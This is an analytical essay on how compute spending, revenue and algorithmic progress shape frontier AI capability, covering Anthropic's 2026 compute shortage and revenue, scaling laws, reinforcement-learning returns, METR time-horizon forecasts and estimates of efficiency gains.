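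Amodei said that Anthropic had prepared for roughly tenfold yearly growth and that demand grew at an eightyfold yearly rate, according to AI Productivity, a website relaying CNBC. Over one quarter, tenfold yearly growth multiplies demand by about 1.8, and eightyfold yearly growth multiplies it by about three. Demand at the end of the quarter was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for, not eight times. That is still a large shortfall for a company that can't quickly add chips.

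Customers felt much of the compute shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers hitting usage limits and outages in April, and Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the downtime drove some business clients to competitors. But Anthropic's research spending grew almost fivefold from the first half of one year to the first half of the next, while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold. The company evidently didn't make a wholesale shift of chips from research to customers.

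The half-year totals can't rule out a squeeze on research in particular months, because they wouldn't show a researcher losing chips in March and getting them back in May. Nor do they show how much research Anthropic would have done if demand had matched its plan. The company's preferences are clearer in the third quarter, when it paid a premium for short-term capacity. This suggests that both customers and research were worth more to it than the high price of extra chips. Revenue from customers let Anthropic add capacity instead of choosing between the two.

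The economist Li Gan has modelled what happens when the choice can't be avoided. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the pace of capability progress as

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε.

F is the capability of the current model, K is the developer's total compute, and x is the share of that compute that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) rises with F because better models speed up research. The exponent ε describes how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan assumes that ε is one half, so halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71% of its previous level.

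In Gan's baseline, a developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that beats top human experts, and total compute doubles every six months. Halving the share of compute used for research from 50% to 25% delays the expert-beating AI by 4.1 months. If compute weren't growing, the same cut would delay it by 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. This helps explain why customers may slow research less than their share of chips would suggest, especially if their money keeps total compute growing. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes most of the other numbers, so the model can't establish how long a real delay would be.

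Gan mainly asks whether chips for a third use of compute, AI safety research, should come from customers or from capability research. Taking chips from customers reduces their service now. Taking them from capability research delays better models and also delays the end of that research, when its chips could serve customers. Under Gan's assumptions, taking chips from capability research does less harm if that research uses more than about 64% of compute. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which is above the threshold.

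This conclusion is uncertain because the 73% includes free users and safety research. Free users took up to 7% of compute on Tom's Hardware's estimate, and Gan cites safety research as about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026. Without these, about 62% is left for capability research and internal use, just below the 64% threshold. Free users may have taken less than 7%, which would raise the figure. Anthropic's published accounts are not detailed enough to show whether the true figure is above or below the threshold.

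### Revenue depends on new models

Anthropic stated in its amended prospectus that more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the six months to 30 September 2026. That is at least $13.6 billion from models that customers could not have bought in March. It is the strongest evidence that capability drives revenue as well as the other way round.

The figure overstates how much new models add. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a month on one version of Claude and switches to its successor on the day of release, still spending $1 million. The statistic counts all of that money toward the new model, even though the release brought in nothing extra. A release is worth the spending it wins or keeps from going elsewhere, which the filing doesn't measure.

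Existing customers accounted for much of the growth, which fits the idea that better models lead people to use more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier, excluding individual Pro and Max subscribers, spent about nine times as much in the latest quarter as in the same quarter a year before. Total quarterly revenue was about 12 times as high. Some of the increase in existing customers' spending could also have come from companies adopting unchanged tools more widely.

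The third quarter provides a rough test in the other direction. Mowshowitz links the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', saying that users disliked several Opus releases and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. An Economist article carried by Hindustan Times reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had risen tenfold since early August. Meta and Microsoft, both large Anthropic customers, were pushing their staff towards in-house tools. Companies had also started to cap what their engineers could spend on AI, which would slow sales even for the best model. Mowshowitz's explanation is plausible, but one quarter with so many simultaneous changes can't confirm it.

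If revenue does fade when a developer stops releasing better models, research is partly a cost of keeping existing customers. OnlyCFO makes this point about Anthropic's profit margins. Software companies can sell a product for years after developing it, whereas most of Anthropic's sales come from models a few months old. If half of its research and development spending counted as a cost of serving customers, its gross margin in the first half of 2026 would fall from 85% to about 55%. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the choice of half is arbitrary. But this reliance on new models does explain why Anthropic might protect its researchers' chips during a shortage. A developer that gave all those chips to customers could increase sales for a few months and then lose those sales.

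Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* argues that the advantage of frontier models is shrinking. Meta built a good product on models weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and the chief executive of the software company SAP said that customers don't always need the best model. If more customers settle for weaker models, new models will bring in less revenue, and developers will have less money and less reason to build them. Anthropic's 80% figure is about customers moving to newer versions of Claude, which they might do even if they would also accept a cheaper model from another company, so it doesn't refute the argument.

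Anthropic's investment fairly clearly came before its surge in revenue. Claude Code, its coding agent, came out in early 2025, when the company took in $376 million in a quarter. That year it spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure against revenue of $4.6 billion, so investors paid for the models that produced the surge of early 2026. Revenue couldn't have caused those models, although the expectation of revenue persuaded investors to pay for them. Customers' money can have had a large effect only on later models, and much of that effect should appear in 2027 and after because chips have long lead times.

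### Revenue as a forecasting signal

Revenue is an attractive measure of AI progress because it reflects what people will pay for on real work and has no upper limit, whereas a benchmark stops being informative when models solve nearly all of it. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) argued that Anthropic would be a barometer of AI progress because most of its revenue came from other companies building on its models, and that revenue would rise and fall with the strength of the technology.

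The simplest way to use revenue in a forecast is to extend its growth. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew roughly tenfold a year, from $87 million in January 2024 to about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A forecaster could estimate when AI revenue would reach, say, a tenth of the world's wage bill, and treat that date as a rough guide to when AI could do a tenth of the world's paid work.

Anthropic's recent revenue shows how badly extrapolation can fail. A forecaster extending the tenfold annual trend from the end of 2025 would have expected a run rate of about $23 billion in late May 2026, but it reached $47 billion. Switching then to the growth rate of those five months would have predicted about $180 billion by the end of September. Third-quarter revenue corresponds to an average annual rate of about $68 billion, much closer to the $51 billion that the original trend would have predicted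 for the end of September. When growth is this uneven, a forecast depends more on which months it is based on than on the technology.

Monthly figures are even more volatile. The former Wall Street analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew 88% in February 2026 and 4% in September, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). About 83% of revenue in the first half of the year came from usage charges and little came from subscriptions, so customers can cut their spending from one week to the next. Anthropic says seasonal effects may explain the summer slowdown, an explanation The Irish Times finds odd for a company growing so fast.

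This volatility directly affects Anthropic's reported run rate. The company multiplies usage charges from the latest 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times current monthly subscription revenue. A hypothetical company with $4 billion in usage charges over those 28 days and $0.5 billion in monthly subscriptions would have a run rate of $58 billion, with $52 billion from usage and $6 billion from subscriptions. If heavy use during a product launch added $1 billion to the 28-day total, the run rate would rise by $13 billion, even if usage returned to normal the following month.

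Falling prices also make revenue a less reliable measure of capability. If a new model does each task for 40% less, customers must buy two-thirds more tasks for revenue to stay level, so progress that makes AI cheaper could show up as flat sales. Chip shortages also distort revenue, because a developer can't sell answers it lacks the chips to produce. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 partly reflected how much compute it had ordered in 2024 and 2025.

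A single company's revenue also rises when it takes customers from a rival, so it is a weak measure of the whole field. Adding up several companies' revenue would help, but they don't all count sales the same way. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before deducting partners' cuts. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, a company reporting gross records $100 and one reporting net records $80. Who the customers are also matters. Two customers supplied 24% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and about 9% of OpenAI's came from its investors Microsoft and SoftBank. Anthropic attributes 5–7% of its 2026 revenue to companies using its products against its rules. OnlyCFO takes these to be mostly rivals training their own models on Claude's answers.

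Anthropic's monthly revenue growth slowed sharply between February and September 2026, although 4% a month still compounds to about 60% a year. METR, which had access to the company's unreleased models, found no sign that capability was slowing, so sales alone could have misled a forecaster about the pace of AI progress. Revenue could lag capability by some months, since customers can only buy what has been released.

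## How more compute becomes more capability

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. It reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it always gives it one tenth. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output.

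Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, and formulas called scaling laws describe this relationship. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that researchers can fit such a formula to many small, cheap training runs and then forecast the loss of a much larger one. A developer can therefore estimate what a bigger run would achieve before raising the money for it.

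### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 400 models. It takes its name, Chinchilla, from a model they trained according to its results:

L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because language can't be predicted perfectly. The term a/N^p is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in language, and b/D^q is the extra loss from having seen too little text. The constants a, b, p and q come from the fit. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D.

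A developer with a fixed C has to choose between a larger model and more text. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for the N that gives the lowest loss leads to

p × a/N^p = q × b/D^q.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the fitted values of p and q are close. If they are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget, and Hoffmann and colleagues put that ratio at about 20. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

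With a constant ratio, N and D each grow with the square root of C, and the avoidable part of the loss follows a power law:

L − L₀ = constant × C^(−p/2)

If p is 0.3, a round number chosen for illustration, doubling the compute removes about 10% of the avoidable loss. Each halving of the avoidable loss takes about 100 times as much compute as the last. At constant prices and with unchanged methods, a developer that had spent $10 million on a run would need $1 billion for the next halving and $100 billion for the one after. Steady improvement through pre-training alone therefore needs budgets that grow exponentially.

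A lower loss doesn't translate directly into more useful answers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues also compared their models on such tasks. Loss is also harder to forecast for much larger runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones. The errors grew as the gap in compute widened, so forecasts are least reliable for developers planning runs far larger than any before.

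Chinchilla also let developers train better models on the same budget. An earlier scaling law, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, favoured very large models trained on little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, before the models had finished improving. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculate that switching to the Chinchilla ratio reduced loss as much as using 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times the compute for one the size of Google's PaLM.

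Developers with many customers now deliberately train on more than twenty tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) describes how Meta trained its Llama models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The more requests a developer expects, the more it saves by running a smaller model, so a large user base can lead it to accept a higher loss for the same training budget.

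### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024 developers have also used compute for reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and for letting the finished model write out more intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more inference. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, although larger pre-training runs still help.

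In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that continuing to improve models through reinforcement learning takes a very large amount of compute. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute.

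Ord checked this against later models. A chart for o3, o1's successor, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3's results, as Ord's rule predicts.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two outside estimates suggest that matching the gain from 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so an improvement the size of a GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord links this to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pre-training it gets feedback on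 every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

The early gains still took little additional compute because reinforcement learning started with almost none. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total, counting pre-training as 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
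|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought the other leading developers were close behind, and that one more tenfold increase would end cheap scaling. A million-fold increase from Grok 4's level would use about five years of the world's electricity output. He concluded that most later gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

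Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter article giving its writers' own views, accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The savings come from training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and using better chips and software. The article acknowledges that small models may do better on benchmarks than in practice,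 which would exaggerate the savings.

Epoch AI also finds Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning too thin to support his 10,000-fold figure. He read the slopes from a handful of points on OpenAI's o1 charts, which have no numbers on their compute axes. The gain from more compute also depends on the method. In one smaller study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older one. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a commentary on a research paper with the same title, Ericsson (2025) complains that the field talked constantly about scaling reinforcement learning but had barely studied how its methods scale. No public study of reinforcement learning is comparable to Chinchilla, which used 400 models to study pre-training.

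Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen quickly, but that much of the progress at the top had required more expensive models. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* attributes some of the rise in inference costs to models doing larger tasks. A model that can complete a ten-hour job uses more tokens on it than on a one-hour job, just as a person would spend more hours, and the cost can still be low compared with the person's pay.

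Ord is probably right that reinforcement learning gives poor returns if the method stays fixed, and Epoch AI is right that the method has not stayed fixed. AI developers did better in the year after Ord's essay than his conclusion suggested. METR found no slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, though it couldn't show that reinforcement learning was the reason. Falling inference prices matter more to the effect of money than the exact slope does. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a developer or customer willing to pay ten times as much can get a given capability about 12 to 17 months earlier, provided that extra inference can produce it at all.

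### From compute growth to horizon growth

Scaling laws describe loss and benchmark scores, and neither converts easily into the length of task a model can do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) connect compute directly to METR's time horizon. Their argument uses four quantities:

- H is the 50% time horizon.
- C is training compute.
- X is experimental compute, the part of research compute that goes into experiments.
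- A is the gain from better methods, so A × C is effective compute.

The growth rate of H is written g_H, and likewise for the other quantities. Each growth rate is the yearly change in the quantity's natural logarithm, so something that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.69.

They begin with the assumption that the horizon depends only on effective compute, through some smooth function F:

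H = F(A × C)

Differentiating with respect to time gives dH/dt = F′(A × C) × (A × dC/dt + C × dA/dt). Dividing by H and moving A × C outside the bracket turns this into growth rates:

g_H = γ × (g_C + g_A), where γ = A × C × F′(A × C) / H

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same.

Next they need an equation for methods. They borrow one that economists use for research in general:

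dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much a larger experiment budget speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives g_A = k × X^λ / A^β. If X^λ grows faster than A^β, methods improve faster and faster until A^β catches up. If it grows more slowly, progress on methods slows down. Either way, the two end up growing at the same rate, so λ × g_X = β × g_A, and therefore

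g_A = (λ/β) × g_X.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months when compute grows as fast as it has. If a developer froze its experiment budget, the growth rate of A would fall towards zero.

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g as research compute as a whole, then

g_H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

To show that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, they also need γ to be constant. They infer that it is because OpenAI's research compute and the horizon both grew at roughly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which could not have happened if γ had changed much while λ/β stayed the same. If γ is constant, F is a power law, with H proportional to (A × C)^γ. On this theory, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

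They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute while methods stay fixed would multiply the horizon by about 1.4. Doubling all research compute, and waiting for methods to improve in response, would multiply it by about 1.85. That is fairly close to OpenAI's record, where research compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

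The steady historical trends are an input to this argument, so they can't also count as evidence for it. The result also depends heavily on assuming that compute limits research and labour does not. With human researchers added to the equation, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could make a much larger difference, and Whitfill and colleagues state that their result holds only until AI can speed up its own development without more chips.

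### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

If γ is constant, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon and compute are plotted on logarithmic scales. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 suit this test because each is a family of models in several sizes, trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, but for Llama they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

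The analysis used 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. It fitted a single slope to all of them, with a separate average level for each combination of model family and benchmark. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those averages (shared-slope R² = 0.906).

The largest models did worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest model had far fewer tokens per parameter than the smallest and got less from its compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, and then the smallest amount of compute that could have reached that loss with the best ratio of tokens to parameters. With this adjusted compute, the shared-slope R² rose to 0.949.

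A curve fitted slightly better still, at 0.972, and its slope fell as compute grew. If the relationship really is curved, each doubling of compute adds less to the horizon than the last. The adjustment is uncertain at the top end because it applies the Chinchilla formula to a model nearly six times the size of Chinchilla.

Whitfill and colleagues describe this evidence as limited, and the test is narrower than its R² suggests. It covers only two model families, and a larger model usually does better than a smaller one from the same family, regardless of which theory is correct. Both families date from 2024 and do little of the long reasoning that later models rely on. The test also checks only γ and holds methods fixed, so it can't show whether more experimental compute leads to better methods, a link that accounts for nearly half of the predicted growth.

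### What slower compute growth would do

A slowdown delays distant milestones the most. Going from a one-hour horizon to one working month, about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, that takes 52 months. If compute growth halves, the doubling time becomes 14 months and the total rises to about 103 months, more than four years longer. Halving here applies to the logarithmic rate, so compute that had grown 3.5-fold a year would grow about 1.9-fold. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), which gives the 167-hour figure, reports that METR's original trend pointed to a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

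Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI. They pieced together its research spending since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, converted dollars into operations, and extended the series to 2030 using OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in the press in September 2025. Under those plans, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, after which growth slows. They assumed compute growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate and chips would keep getting cheaper as before.

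On this path, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, while extending the old trend would give 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the doublings it needs come after the slowdown. For example, if the doubling time is seven months for three years and 14 months after that, a milestone six doublings away comes six months late, and one ten doublings away comes 34 months late. If the returns to compute also fall, as the curved fit suggests, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

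The projected dates already look too late. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, which leaves at most 3.4 doublings to a working month. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, 2.9 of those would happen by January 2028, before OpenAI's planned slowdown takes full effect. METR regards readings that high as unreliable, but the horizon would have to be several times shorter for 2033 to look right. The theory may still be right about how the horizon responds to compute, but from a much higher starting level. Spending plans also change, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026.

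Some kind of slowdown remains plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and argues that producing compute faster would require dramatic economic changes.

### Whether research compute sped up too

If the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of research compute, compute must have grown faster since 2024 to explain the faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% increase in the horizon's growth rate to October 2024. Going from a seven-month doubling time to the commonly cited four months is a 75% increase. If research compute had been growing 3.5-fold a year, it would have had to grow 5.8-fold a year in the first case and about ninefold in the second.

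*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post that predicted a return to slower growth, found that training compute had kept growing three- to fourfold a year while the time horizon grew much faster. It concluded that developers had got about two years of extra progress "for free" and that capability depends less on compute than people had believed. METR is also confident that training compute did not cause Anthropic's later acceleration. This counts against Benjamin Todd's suggestion, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large and unsustainable rise in training compute might explain the jump at Claude Mythos.

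But training runs use only a small part of research compute. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume training is a tenth of the total, based on an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024. The other nine tenths could have grown faster without outsiders noticing.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of the theory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's total compute spending at fourfold a year. If its research compute had been growing at the same rate, a 90% faster pace of progress would require that growth to rise to about fourteenfold a year. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. By the theory's arithmetic, that explains a pace only about 15% faster. The comparison is crude because it measures compute in dollars rather than operations, and because the half-year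 totals start before the acceleration did.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives compute a larger role. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, and the prospectus supports the direction of his adjustment, since research spending grew faster than total compute spending. It doesn't establish how large the adjustment should be. The evidence that Anthropic redacted might not either, since much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI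 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Part of the missing compute may also be inference, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out of research compute. That made sense when few researchers used coding agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on such agents, at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. This spending is small enough to double many times without noticeably changing company totals, but it is now a real input to research.

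If growth in research compute did not speed up enough, something else must have changed, and the effect of a future spending slowdown depends on what it was. Reasoning models may have raised γ, so that each doubling of compute adds more to the horizon. Developers may instead have had a one-off gain from expanding reinforcement learning from a tiny base, after which the old pace would return. Or AI may have become a large part of the research workforce, so compute would no longer be the only input that matters. The table shows how long it would take to go from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one under each explanation, if compute growth either continues or halves immediately.

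| What changed after 2024 | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| Higher return on each doubling of compute | 14 months | 27 months |
| One-off gain, now used up | 24 months | 47 months |
| AI doing research work | 14 months or less | Less than 27 months |

These are illustrations, with a four-month doubling time in the top and bottom rows and a seven-month one in the middle. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures. The best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. A one-off gain alone can't easily explain the steeper trend. But reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference all arrived within a few months of each other, so benchmark data can't separate their effects. METR's finding that Anthropic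 was still speeding up in October 2026 is also evidence against a gain that had already run out. It fits either a higher return on compute or AI doing research. These explanations differ mainly in how much progress a developer would lose if its money stopped growing.

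## Progress that comes from better methods instead of more spending

If a developer's money stopped growing, how much progress it lost would depend largely on how fast its methods improve. Published estimates of that rate range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. At a threefold rate, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better methods make the compute about three times as effective. Together, these multiply effective compute about elevenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, spending accounts for 38% of the growth and methods for 45%. If methods made compute ten times as effective each year instead of three,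 spending's share would fall to 25%.

### Why the estimates differ

The older figure of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training. Whitfill and colleagues got a similar figure, 3.5-fold a year, from their work on time horizons.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using the approach behind the ECI, and related each model's score to its training compute:

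S = k × ln C + b

S is the score, C is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, an average across Meta's Llama families, each of which has models of different sizes that share a training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For the score to stay constant, ln C would have to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which is about a sixfold cut in compute.

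Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it can change the estimated gain a lot. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, and their full range is 1 to 50 times.

Their model also gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue if training compute stopped growing. The best score has risen by about 0.55 a year, and better methods alone would raise it by about 0.3, a little over half as much. Given the uncertainty in k, the share could be from about a fifth to nine-tenths. The estimate assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate.

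In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. It tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each successive level on a benchmark index from the company Artificial Analysis. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average across levels.

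Catching up can be much faster than moving the frontier. Latecomers know that the capability is achievable, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the output of the leader's model. MIRI's analysis also includes gains from post-training. For both reasons, its rate is a poor guide to how fast the leading developer would improve on a fixed budget.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Both were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute, which would make them unusually easy to match. The post's author reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16, so Shah withdrew that claim. He still thought the method was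 unreliable because the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. Both agreed that three times a year was too low for catching up.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter article by Anson Ho, reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year. Ho warns that most of the estimates lack good data on reinforcement learning and other later training. One of his own papers also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make its estimated growth rate up to nine times lower.

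| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3.5 times | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, frontier models | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, one writer's best guess | 10 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2–200 |

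Some of the measured gain from better methods comes from compute used on other models. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute, so they attribute the whole saving to better methods. Better data can also be expensive. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and that Surge AI, which sells data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

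### Developers with different budgets

Comparing developers at about the same date helps separate the effect of spending from the general trend. Few companies publish the compute behind a particular model, so the table uses whatever is known about compute or spending. Values in the ECI column are converted linearly from Ho and colleagues' scale, using GPT-4 and GPT-5, which have scores on both scales.

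| Model | Release | Compute or spending | Ho and colleagues' score | Approximate ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁶ operations, by a commenter's rough figure | 2.09 | 137 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Not public | 2.51 | 147 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Company spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure in 2025 | 2.26 | 141 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About five times GPT-5's training compute | 2.51 | 147 |
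| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Company's total costs were $34 billion in 2025 | 2.65 | 150 |

GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, which is about a year of frontier progress in six months. It probably used less training compute, though OpenAI hasn't published the figure for either model. The gain overstates how much methods improved in those six months, because GPT-4.5 lacked the long reasoning that OpenAI had already introduced with o1, which scored 2.28, also higher than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored only 0.14 higher than o3, or about three months of progress in just under four months.

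A smaller training run also does not mean that OpenAI spent less. Final runs used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so compute saved on one run could go to more experiments. GPT-4.5 may also have helped train its successors, and Ho sees some chance that it helped train o3.

xAI shows what heavy spending can buy. The company, founded in 2023, matched o3 within about two years. But GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Meta's lead among models with downloadable parameters, known as open-weight models, also proved short-lived. At the capability level that Llama 3.1 405B reached in July 2024, MIRI's estimate of the required compute fell about 200-fold a year. One important data point was EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks, which would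 exaggerate the fall.

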